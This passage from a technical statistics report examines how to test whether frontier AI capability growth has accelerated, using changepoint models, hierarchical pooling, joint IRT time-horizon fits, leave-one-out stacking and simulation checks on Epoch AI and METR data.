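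Fan and Mackey estimate the distribution of these break probabilities from the data. This is reasonable for one of their applications, which has 401 share prices, but four benchmarks provide far too little information to estimate it, so the analyst would have to choose the distribution. Fan and Mackey's model also starts afresh after each break, so it would have to be adapted to handle hinges.

At the other extreme, each benchmark can have its own changepoint date, drawn from a common distribution in the same way as the speed-ups. *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (2026) applies this structure to individual subjects, giving each one two slopes, a changepoint date and a transition that can be sharp or gradual. If the dates differ, the average slope rises gradually even when every individual change is sudden. A smooth bend in a combined AI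 index could therefore come from several sharp breaks at different times.

Capability data are rarely sufficient to estimate a separate break date for each benchmark. With the ECI's 17 points, the 90% interval for a single break date was nearly two years wide, and most individual benchmarks cover a shorter period. A sensible compromise is to fit a common date, let each benchmark differ from it by perhaps a few months either way, and then check the result against a model with fully separate dates.

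### Epoch AI's comparison of four metrics

In the closest existing study, a report from April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether capabilities had accelerated on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, including the smooth curves and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described earlier.

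The analysts judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. They fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months, a period they chose in advance. They also dropped observations one at a time to see whether the ranking changed, and treated a curve as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

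Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onwards would predict. Across those three, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. On the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

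Predicting later data is a good test because a flexible curve doesn't score better by fitting noise in the earlier data. But the series allow few such tests. The first fit to the ECI ends in June 2024, before OpenAI released a reasoning model, so the advantage of the separate lines must come from later rounds. The method also ranks curves without giving a probability that growth sped up.

The split by type of model compares two kinds of model that developers released during the same period, so it is not quite a changepoint either. On frontier points, though, it is nearly the same as a jump followed by a new slope, because every model that advanced the frontier in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* after the autumn of 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI also notes that the "reasoning model" label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement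 learning and more computing power spent on each answer. The fit can't separate the effects of these changes.

Epoch AI analysed the metrics side by side without pooling them. A hierarchical model would add a probability for a typical speed-up, an estimate of how much speed-ups differ, and a prediction for a fifth metric. The analyst would also have to account for overlap between the metrics. The questions in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, count towards both the mathematics index and the ECI, and many of the same models appear in all four series. Because of this overlap, finding an acceleration in three of the four metrics is much weaker evidence than finding three independent accelerations.

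Pooling would matter most for WeirdML V2, which has only about one year of data from before reasoning models. The invented example has the same pattern, with three benchmarks that speed up and a fourth whose estimated speed-up is zero. If the fourth benchmark's standard error were 0.8 instead of 0.4, partial pooling with ω at 0.5 would move its estimate from 0 to 0.58, and the probability that it sped up would be 88% (own calculation, assuming independent errors). A short series that shows no acceleration is therefore quite compatible with a real speed-up.

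Pooling assumes, however, that the analyst has no reason to expect a particular benchmark to differ from the others, and there is a reason to expect this of WeirdML V2. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. An analyst who accepts this should give benchmarks of that kind their own typical speed-up instead of pulling them towards the mathematics tests. With only one such benchmark, the estimate of that typical speed-up would depend almost entirely on the prior.

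### Pooling slopes or pooling scores

Another approach is to combine the scores into one index, such as the ECI, and then look for a break in its trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this and finds a break in April 2024. The frontier's slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the paper's detection threshold of 2.

The index has a large practical advantage because it joins old benchmarks to new ones, so it can follow progress over a period that no single benchmark covers. Without an index, a benchmark can contribute to an estimate of δ only if it has useful scores on both sides of the break, and few benchmarks stay useful that long.

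Some evidence suggests that pooling also improves predictions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared ways of forecasting frontier scores on six benchmarks, using 38 models. Fitting each benchmark separately against release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a general capability score from the date, and then the benchmark score from that, reduced the error to 8.2 points. The comparison does not show how well partial pooling would have done, and it tested how well the methods forecast scores, not how well they detect changepoints.

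Similarly, Hardy and colleagues found that the slope on model size had a reliability of 0.53 for raw scores but 0.97 for a general ability factor, which they estimated from the answers to individual questions. A general factor can therefore have a stable trend even when the separate benchmarks do not.

An index assumes how much trends vary across benchmarks instead of estimating it. If half of its benchmarks double their pace and the rest keep the same pace, the index shows the same moderate acceleration as it would if every benchmark had sped up moderately. Its weights can also be arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence without adding any data. A hierarchical model that includes the high correlation between the two halves' errors would give them little extra weight.

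As a compromise between these two methods, an analyst can build one index for each kind of skill and pool the slope changes across the indices. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) takes the first step by estimating four abilities for every model (roughly abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests), and it tracks the frontier on three of them. Progress on the agent tasks seems to be accelerating, and a single index would hide this difference by averaging across skills.

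The data barely support even four abilities. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of four abilities. One of the assumptions that fixed this is that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, and by more after a longer gap. This prior is reasonable, but it builds a trend into the abilities before anyone looks for a break in them. An analyst testing for acceleration should check that the result holds under a weaker version of the prior.

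For now, a few skill indices with partial pooling seem the best choice, because they keep the long series and still allow skills to differ. The slope estimates have to include the uncertainty in each index, including errors that the indices share.

### Which benchmarks are in the pool

A hierarchical model can generalise only to benchmarks like those it was fitted to. Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both subjects, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so adding more METR results would not fill this gap.

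*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports rank correlations between models' release dates and their success when given large computing budgets. A correlation of 1 means that every newer model did better. The correlation was 0.94 for hacking challenges and 0.87 for FrontierMath, but 0.41 for SWE-Bench Pro, a hard software test, and only 0.07 for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. A pool without tests like HealthBench would underestimate how much trends vary between benchmarks, making predictions about skills outside the pool too confident.

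*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that the slope of capability over time is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. This suggests that dropping a few tests from an existing collection would change the slope little, but it isn't evidence about kinds of task that the collection never included.

A change in which developer leads can also make trends differ between benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing that researcher's work, Claude models score above their general index on software engineering and below it on mathematics. If Anthropic takes the lead from a developer with the opposite strengths, the frontier can appear to speed up on software and slow down on mathematics even if both developers keep improving at the same rate as before.

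Saturation also distorts the pool by changing which tests can still distinguish models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the best scores on five benchmarks from 2020 to 2025, which rise together but reach 90% at different times. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports a statistical analysis in which a benchmark's age and test set size had the most consistent effects on saturation.

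A nearly saturated test makes a real acceleration look like a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview looked about as good as GPT-5.5 on the hacking benchmarks first used to compare them, partly because both were close to the maximum score. Newer, harder tests revealed a large gap. An index of about fifteen benchmarks put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

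Converting scores to a log-odds scale removes much of this bias, and the standard errors should then grow as a test saturates. On that scale, a score of 95% has about 2.3 times the standard error of a score of 50% with the same number of questions (own calculation). A saturated test therefore loses most of its influence even if no one removes it.

Removing benchmarks by hand is riskier. An analyst who drops a benchmark because its trend has flattened is selecting on the result, since a real slowdown would also flatten the trend. It is better to set a rule in advance that depends only on the score, such as ignoring results above 90%. Even then, the benchmarks that remain usable across a break will tend to be those on which progress was slow. New benchmarks can't correct this, because those introduced after the break have no earlier slope for comparison.

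## Fitting task results and the trend in one model

Most estimates of how fast time horizons grow come from two separate fits. METR first fits a success curve to each AI model's task results, which gives one horizon per model, and then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons. A joint model estimates task difficulty, AI model ability and the trend together. The difference matters most for the newest AI models, because their horizons depend on a few long tasks and the separate line fit ignores how uncertain those horizons are.

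### The layers of a joint model

A joint model with a hinge has three layers:

- Result: P(AI model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ × (θᵢ − dⱼ)))
- Difficulty: dⱼ = k₀ + k × ln(human timeⱼ) + vⱼ
- Ability: θᵢ = m + b × tᵢ + δ × max(0, tᵢ − c) + uᵢ

The first line is the usual IRT curve. The second includes vⱼ so that two tasks can differ in difficulty for AI even if people take equally long to do them. The third includes uᵢ so that two AI models released on the same day can differ in ability. Setting δ to zero gives a straight trend.

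The software draws thousands of sets of values from the posterior. Each set contains a difficulty for every task, an ability for every AI model and a matching trend. If one draw makes the long tasks slightly easier, it also lowers the abilities of the AI models that solved them and adjusts the slope to match. The spread of b and δ across the draws therefore includes the uncertainty about task difficulties and model abilities.

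An analyst can approximate this by giving each horizon its own error in the second fit, but treating those errors as independent ignores the error that the horizons share. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise than their individual intervals suggest, because the models' performance is correlated. Suppose two AI models came out a year apart and each log horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The growth rate between them has a standard error of 0.7 doublings a year if the errors are independent, but only 0.3 if their correlation is 0.8 (own calculation).

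Other shared errors change the slope of the trend. When task lengths are estimated with noise, the longest estimates are probably too high, which raises the horizons of the strongest models most. In an analysis for METR in March 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry estimated this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7.6, but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. A correction of that size would lower the growth rate between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which are half a year apart, by 1.3 doublings a year (own calculation). Barry stressed that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% cut.

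Joint fitting can hide a break in the trend, because the assumed trend also affects the estimated abilities. Suppose the newest AI model appears 2 doublings above a straight trend, with a measurement error of 1 doubling, and AI models typically scatter around the trend by 0.7 doublings. A joint model with a straight trend would place it only about 0.7 doublings above the line (own calculation). If an analyst then looked for a break in those estimates, the first fit would already have removed much of it. To avoid this, the analyst has to put the hinge inside the joint model or estimate the abilities without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian do in their refit of METR's data.

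### The February 2026 reanalysis

The fullest published attempt is Moss's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss fitted a Bayesian model with these layers to METR's task results, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In this model, the discrimination aⱼ varies by task, as is usual in educational testing, whereas METR's curves vary in steepness by AI model.

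Moss found that the time a task takes humans only loosely predicts how hard it is for AI. One standard deviation of difficulty not explained by human time is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long, so about two-thirds of ten-minute tasks would be as hard for AI as typical tasks of 2 to 47 minutes (own calculation). Two standard deviations are equivalent to making a task about 23 times as long.

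The growth rate hardly changed. With a straight trend, horizons doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate. Moss warned that this interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

Moss then replaced the straight line with a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well. Their forecasts for when an AI model would have a 50% horizon of one month were quite different:

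| Trend in ability | Average forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never reaches it | |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart here, and 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the results contained practically no information about it.

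These forecasts date from February 2026. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027 (own calculation), which is earlier than the straight line's forecast interval but within the other two. This is only mild evidence for the accelerating shapes, because METR changed its tasks between February and November.

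### Leave-one-out scores and stacking weights

Moss compared the shapes by their leave-one-out scores, also called the ELPD. To calculate this score, the analyst fits the statistical model to every observation except one and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the omitted observation. The analyst repeats this for every observation and adds up the logarithms. Software usually approximates the refits from a single fit.

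The best and worst of Moss's four shapes differed by at most about 6 points. Over roughly 4,000 combinations of AI model and task, this means the better shape gave each actual result a probability about 0.15% higher on average (own calculation). The 6 points are not the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which would mean odds of 400 to 1.

A Bayes factor compares models by their marginal likelihoods. Each marginal likelihood is the product of predictions made in order, starting from the prior alone, so a wide prior lowers it by making the early predictions poor. A leave-one-out prediction uses all the other observations, so the prior has much less influence. Analysts worried about arbitrary priors may prefer this, but a leave-one-out score can't be combined with prior odds to give a probability that growth sped up.

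The choice of what to leave out matters more here. The usual software leaves out one task result at a time. The AI model's other results already show its ability, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. If Moss's scores are of this kind, four trend shapes would get similar scores even if one of them was badly wrong. A test of the trend has to leave out all of an AI model's results, and a test of the trend's forecasts has to leave out all later AI models too, as Epoch AI did when it compared curves on four metrics.

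Leaving out groups of tasks tests the success curve instead. In an analysis for METR, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and found that a single steepness shared by all AI models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures. A joint model can therefore reasonably use one steepness for all AI models, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

Stacking turns leave-one-out predictions into weights. It looks for the blend of statistical models that would have predicted the missing observations best, by choosing weights w that add up to one and maximise:

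Σᵢ ln(w₁ × p₁ᵢ + w₂ × p₂ᵢ + …)

Here p₁ᵢ is the probability that the first statistical model gave to observation i when it was left out.

Suppose there are ten observations. Model A gave 80% to what actually happened in six cases and 20% in the other four, while model B did the reverse. Stacking, which looks for the best blend of the two, gives A a weight of 67%. If the models had made these predictions in sequence, starting from their priors, the Bayes factor for A would be 16, and equal prior odds would give A a probability of 94% (own calculation). The stacking weight is lower because B improves the blend's predictions even if A is much more likely to be the true model. When two models predict almost the same thing, every blend scores about equally well, so the weights may mean very little.

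### The early data and the break

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, replied to Moss that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curves to fit this longer record badly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores were within about 3 points of each other, but the AI models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

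Moss still preferred to use only the newer data, partly because the kink falls near the start of that data. This is sensible for a forecast but a bad choice for judging whether growth has sped up, because it discards most of the evidence about the earlier pace.

Moss had wanted to fit two straight lines with a break but decided against it because of the computing time. A data science student later fitted that model and replied with the results. The break came in early 2024, with a slope of 0.41 before it and 3.14 after it. The broken trend received 64% of the stacking weight against a straight line. The student said that the two fitted almost equally well and that the result only slightly favored the broken trend.

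The student gave no units for the slopes. If they are doublings per year, horizons doubled every 3.8 months after the break, which is within Moss's interval for the straight line. If they are units of Moss's ability scale, horizons doubled every 2.6 months, well outside it (own calculation). If they are powers of ten per year, the slope of 3.14 means horizons grew more than 1,000 times a year, which is absurd. Doublings per year is the most likely reading, and it implies growth of about 8.8 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's January 2026 update, gives about 10 times.

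The earlier slope looks odd because it implies that horizons grew by only a third in a year, while *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. A fit that began with GPT-4 in March 2023 could produce such a low slope, since it would have only about a year of data before the break, and the best models improved little in that year. The growth rate rose 7.7-fold by the student's figures, in any units, but roughly doubled by the article's figures (own calculation). The ECI series has the same weakness, since its slow early period is largely the pause after GPT-4.

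The 64% stacking weight supports a break in 2024 only weakly. It is not the probability of a break, and dividing 64 by 36 does not give a Bayes factor. The result also comes from the same METR programme as the earlier hinge fits, so it adds little to them. Even the agreement with the ECI may be misleading. Lewis suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain the 2024 acceleration in both series, partly because developers build benchmarks around what current AI models can do.

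### Uncertain task times and the 80% horizon

Moss claimed that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. There are two ways to define such a horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which the AI model would succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon uses a random task of that length instead. At 80%, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it, because success cannot go above 100%, so the marginal horizon is shorter. At 50%, the two effects cancel out and the two horizons are equal.

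METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. Moss calculated 21 minutes for the typical version and 0.8 minutes for the marginal version, and argued that METR was in effect computing the typical one.

Kwa disagreed, arguing that METR fits its curve to every attempt at both hard and easy tasks of a given length, so its result should be closer to the marginal horizon. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read off 110 minutes for Moss's typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal horizon, with METR's 42 minutes in between. Moss accepted that METR's method does not give the typical horizon but doubted that it gives the marginal one either, because it never explicitly averages over task difficulty.

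Barry independently built a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model and agreed that the marginal definition was the right one. But Barry's 80% horizons for the best recent AI models were about twice METR's figures. Barry suspected that the difference from Moss's results came from tasks that no one had completed under timed conditions, whose lengths METR estimates. Barry handled these tasks separately and defined the horizon on timed tasks only. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, which counts errors in the estimated lengths as real differences in difficulty.

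Barry's explanation is plausible. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement. Barry later found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Removing an error of that size would shrink Moss's spread for those tasks from a factor of 4.7 to about 3.1 (own calculation). That would bring the marginal horizon closer to METR's figure, though the spread would still be large.

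A joint model can include this error. The *Bayesian measurement error model* in the manual for Stan, the software Moss used, treats the true values as missing data and models how the measurements arise from them. For task lengths, the model would treat each true human time as another unknown and assume a wide measurement error if METR only estimated the time, or a narrower one if several people completed the task.

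The student built such a layer from METR's records of individual attempts. Moss had suggested a Weibull distribution for the human times, but it predicted them worst, with a leave-one-out score of −1,219. A log-normal distribution scored −1,165 and a heavy-tailed Student-t −1,098. Leaving out one observation at a time does suit this comparison, because each observation is one person's time on a task. The score differences are also far larger than those between the trend shapes. Allowing for more error in the estimated lengths barely changed the student's results.

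Failed attempts are also informative, because a task that many people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Raising every AI model's horizon by the same proportion would not change the growth rate, and neither would switching from typical to marginal horizons if the gap between them stays constant. The dispute about 80% horizons therefore matters a lot for what AI can reliably do now, but much less for whether progress has sped up.

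### How human time enters the model

The estimated growth rate can depend on whether a regression predicts human time from difficulty or difficulty from human time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted an IRT model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. It then used METR's tasks to predict the logarithm of human time from difficulty (R² = 0.81), converted the best AI models' abilities into hours, and found that these hours doubled about every six months.

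Moss predicted difficulty from human time instead. The two regressions give different lines unless the relationship is perfect. Reversing the regression by Liu and colleagues would make their line steeper by a factor of 1/0.81 and shorten their doubling time from six months to about 4.9 (own calculation). That would account for much of the gap between their estimate and Moss's 4.3 months, without any difference in AI progress. The reversed regression matches METR's definition better, since METR starts from tasks of a given length and measures how often an AI model succeeds. Switching regressions multiplies every slope by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of growth after a break to growth before it.

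A curved relationship, like the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's fit, could change that ratio. However, METR's published log horizons are almost a straight-line function of the abilities in the same fit (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method therefore seems to have measured ability rather well but assigned the wrong number of minutes to some ability levels. This makes the published series less distorted for studying acceleration than one would expect from the flat stretch. An analyst testing for a break should put the hinge on ability, as in the third layer above.

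Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, an AI model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%. Some tasks are hard or easy for their length, which Moss's model allows for, but individual AI models also seem to have their own strengths and weaknesses. A joint model that ignores this treats eight attempts as eight independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, all eight would provide less information than two independent attempts (own calculation).

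### Priors chosen by coding assistants

Moss let two AI coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, choose all the priors and judged their choices reasonable. Moss did not test how much other priors would change the results, but expected the effect to be small because there was a lot of data.

That is true for task difficulties and abilities, which thousands of results determine fairly well. But the trend depends on only about 18 AI models, however many tasks each one attempts. If the models are evenly spaced over 2.75 years and scatter around the trend by 0.7 doublings, the yearly change in the growth rate has a standard error of about 0.5 doublings a year (own calculation), compared with growth of about 2.8 doublings a year. A prior of similar width would influence the estimated acceleration as much as all of METR's tasks do. Moss's dates for the quadratic and the power law could therefore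 shift noticeably under other reasonable priors.

The finding that several shapes fit about equally well is safer, because leave-one-out scores depend little on the priors. A Bayes factor for a break would be more sensitive to them, so an assistant that picked a conventional wide prior for δ would have favoured the straight line without anyone intending it.

A human analyst could have chosen the same priors, and publishing the code lets others change them. The harder problem is that nobody stated what the priors on the trend were meant to express. METR's chart may also have been in the assistants' training data, so the growth rates they treated as reasonable could already reflect the results Moss was about to analyse.

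## Checking the analysis and reporting the result

"AI progress has accelerated" can mean several things, and the same fit gives each a different probability, so an analyst should write down the exact claim before calculating anything.

### From posterior draws to a claim

Statistical software usually returns a posterior as several thousand draws. Each draw specifies whether a break occurred and, if so, its date c, the slope b before it and the slope change δ. The probability of a claim is the share of draws in which it is true.

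For the 17 ECI points, a size prior with s = 7 and one break every 20 years gave a 43% probability of a break. Out of 10,000 draws, about 4,300 then come from the hinge and 5,700 from the straight line. The shares are (own calculation):

| Claim | Draws that count | Share of hinge draws | Share of all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break exists | any with a break | 100% | 43% |
| The slope rose | δ above 0 | 97% | 42% |
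| The slope rose by at least half | (b + δ) / b at least 1.5 | 74% | 32% |
| The slope at least doubled | (b + δ) / b at least 2 | 27% | 12% |
| Growth in November 2025 was faster than in November 2023 | δ above 0 and c after November 2023 | 79% | 34% |

The last claim differs from "the slope rose" because of timing. If growth sped up in mid-2023 and then continued at a constant rate, the slope rose, but growth in November 2025 was no faster than two years earlier.

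The third column shows how an analyst can end up with a misleading 99%. With the break fixed at 8 April 2024, the probability that δ is positive is 99.6%. Averaging over the break date lowers it to 97%, and allowing for the possibility of no break lowers it to 42% (own calculation). The first two figures come from a model that assumes a break, so they only compare a rise with a fall. If growth was steady and a few late AI models scored well by luck, that model would still give a high probability of a rise, because it excludes steady growth.

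With a fixed date and a flat prior on δ, a 99% probability that the slope rose is equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.01. One straight-line series in 100 would give a probability above 99%, and one in ten would give a probability above 90%.

### Simulating from the priors and from the fit

Prior predictive simulation tests the priors before the analyst uses the scores. The analyst draws a break date and a slope change from the priors, generates an artificial series, and repeats this many times. The priors fail if many of the series look absurd.

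For the ECI, suppose the early trend continues to April 2024 and then changes slope. With s = 7, 95% of the simulated trends reach between 121 and 165 points by November 2025. With s = 70, the range is −78 to 364 (own calculation). The real frontier rose by only 50 points in four years, so the wider prior clearly fails. The narrower one passes, except that roughly one in eight of its simulated trends falls after the break.

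The prior that treats every way of dividing the 17 points into segments as equally likely fails the same test, because a typical series simulated from it has eight breaks in four years (own calculation).

After fitting the model, the analyst runs a posterior predictive check by simulating new series from it and checking whether the real series would look out of place among them. The comparison needs to use a feature that the model did not fit directly, such as the longest time between records.

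The hinge model fails one such check badly. If the analyst simulates scores at the 17 real release dates, with a typical scatter of 3.1 points, the score falls in about five of the 16 steps from one AI model to the next (own calculation). It never falls in the real series, because the series includes only models that set a record. The likelihood treats the scores as noisy measurements and does not account for this selection. A better statistical model would simulate every major release, including those that didn't set a record, and then take the running maximum as Epoch AI did.

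The pause after GPT-4 is a milder problem. Bogaart and colleagues point out that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the longest lead since, held by o1, lasted just over three months. The fitted hinge rises by 8 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the record rose by less than 1. About 5% of simulated series show a rise that small (own calculation), so the pause is only weak evidence that the model fits poorly.

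### Leaving out influential points

A conclusion that depends on one or two models is fragile, so the analyst should refit the series without them. In the ECI series, with the break kept at April 2024, leaving out any single model changes the estimated rise from 7.1 points a year to between 6.3 and 8.3 (own calculation). The estimated rise therefore does not appear to depend on any single model.

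Leaving out a group tells a different story. Without the four models from before 2023 (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5), the slope goes from 2.7 points a year to 16.2, a rise of 13.6 with a standard error of 2.3 (own calculation):

| Data | Slope before April 2024 | Slope after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 points | 8.3 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| Without the four early models | 2.7 | 16.2 | 13.6 |

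Dropping the noisiest scores hardly changes the later slope, but it cuts the early slope by two-thirds, because the early slope now reflects little except the pause after GPT-4. The Bayes factor for a break on that date rises from 11 to more than 50 (own calculation). The case for a break looks much stronger because nearly all the evidence about how fast AI was improving before the pause is gone.

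*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Adding about 100 benchmark scores from before 2023 reduces its slope ratio from 1.95 to about 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024.

An analyst should drop groups of related points as well as single points. In the daily versions of its series, Epoch AI removed each contiguous block of 10% of the data in turn. For capability data, natural groups are one developer's models, one year's models, or all the models with very wide intervals.

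Refitting can also show how much a data error matters. The 17-point series dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the score probably belongs to the later version. Removing that point changes the estimated rise only from 7.1 to 7.4 (own calculation).

### Counting false breaks

To measure how often a method reports false breaks, the analyst simulates series from a straight line and runs the whole procedure on each, including the search for the best date. The method fails if it often finds a break.

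On simulated data with no acceleration, the detection method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. At the average rate, an alarm would raise a 20% prior probability of acceleration to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration (own calculation). The paper sensibly recommends the method for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

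*TasteVal* (Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to real data. The paper's benchmark tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from the results. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how efficiently models and human experts use computing power to reach a given result. The researchers fitted separate lines before and after every possible break that left at least three models on each side, and recorded the largest F-statistic, which measures how much the second line improves the fit. They then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the errors from a single straight-line fit with replacement.

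The largest F was 26.5, for a break at GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and fewer than one artificial series in 1,000 reached that value. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). When the researchers dropped the two newest models, 82% of their bootstrap samples still showed a significant break, compared with at least 91% under every other variation.

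For a second measure, performance relative to the experts, the best break had an F of only 7.2. The best break did at least as well in 12% of the artificial series, so Jaffe and colleagues kept a single line. If they had fixed the break date in advance, an F of 7.2 would have had a p-value of about 0.01 (own calculation, assuming 15 to 20 models). Most of the difference between 1% and 12% comes from searching over dates.

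The result for the compute multiplier is strong evidence against a straight line, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden. The straight line was too high in the middle of the series and too low at both ends, and smooth acceleration would produce the same pattern. The shuffling also treats the errors of successive models as independent. If good models tend to come in runs, this test underestimates how often false breaks occur.

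In about 10% of 17-point series with no break, the same length as the ECI series, BIC would select a hinge over a straight line. In about 2.5%, the best hinge would improve the fit by as much as the hinge fitted to the actual ECI data does (own calculation, using a formula for independent normal errors, not a simulation). The hinge passes this check reasonably well, though dependence between the records would raise both figures.

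### Counting missed breaks

A method that rarely gives false alarms may also miss real changes. To measure this, the analyst can simulate series with a break of known date and size, then count how often the method finds it.

The chance of detecting a change in a series depends mostly on when the change happened. The table assumes a scatter of about 3.1 points around the trend. The third column gives the rise in growth that BIC would detect 80% of the time if the date of the change were known. The last column assumes four more frontier data points spread evenly over the year after November 2025 (own calculation).

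| Break date | Standard error of δ, 17 points | Rise detected 80% of the time | Standard error of δ, 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 April 2024 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 January 2025 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 1.8 |
| Early May 2025 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 2.0 |

The overall slope is 10.9 points a year. Growth would have had to rise to about 29 points a year in May 2025 for the change to be reliably detectable from the 17 data points. If growth had doubled that month, BIC would have missed the change 63% of the time (own calculation). Finding no recent break in a series is therefore very weak evidence that none has happened.

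A recent break that passes the test will also look too large. For a break in May 2025, the hinge model has the lower BIC only if the estimated rise is at least about 13 points a year (own calculation). If the true rise were 5 points a year, every detected break would have an estimate more than double the true value.

Waiting helps most with recent breaks. Another year of data lowers the standard error for a break in May 2025 from 5.6 to 2.0, but barely improves the estimate for one in January 2023, because new models add no scores to the few from before that break.

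These numbers also help explain why the simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could detect a doubling within three months. Its example has about 60 models a year and noise of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points (own calculation). The real series has noise of 3.1 points. The paper found that noise mattered more than any other factor it varied. Raising noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

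### A reporting template

Costa lists what a dated forecast should report, including the exact target, the benchmark version and how the analyst linked it to earlier versions, the dependence among sources, and a test on later data with rules fixed in advance. A claim of acceleration needs the same information, plus the priors. The template below is filled in for the 17-point series (own calculation).

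| Item | Entry for the ECI |
|---|---|
| Claim | The frontier's growth rate rose at some date between mid-2022 and spring 2025 |
| Data and cut-off date | 17 frontier points, from Gopher (8 December 2021) to Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025), in the version of the index that Epoch AI analysed in December 2025 |
| Models compared | A straight line, and one hinge with every date in that period equally likely |
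| Prior on frequency | One break every 20 years; one every 80 years for a sceptic |
| Prior on size | Normal, centred on zero, s = 7 points a year |
| Bayes factor | 3.4 in favour of the hinge, probably too high because the points are not independent |
| Probability of a break | 43% (sceptic: 15%) |
| Probability of a rise | 42% (sceptic: 14%) |
| Probability of a rise of at least half | 32% (sceptic: 11%) |
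| Probability of at least a doubling | 12% (sceptic: 4%) |
| Simulation from the priors | Acceptable, though one trend in eight falls after the break |
| Simulation from the fit | Fails: simulated scores often fall below earlier ones |
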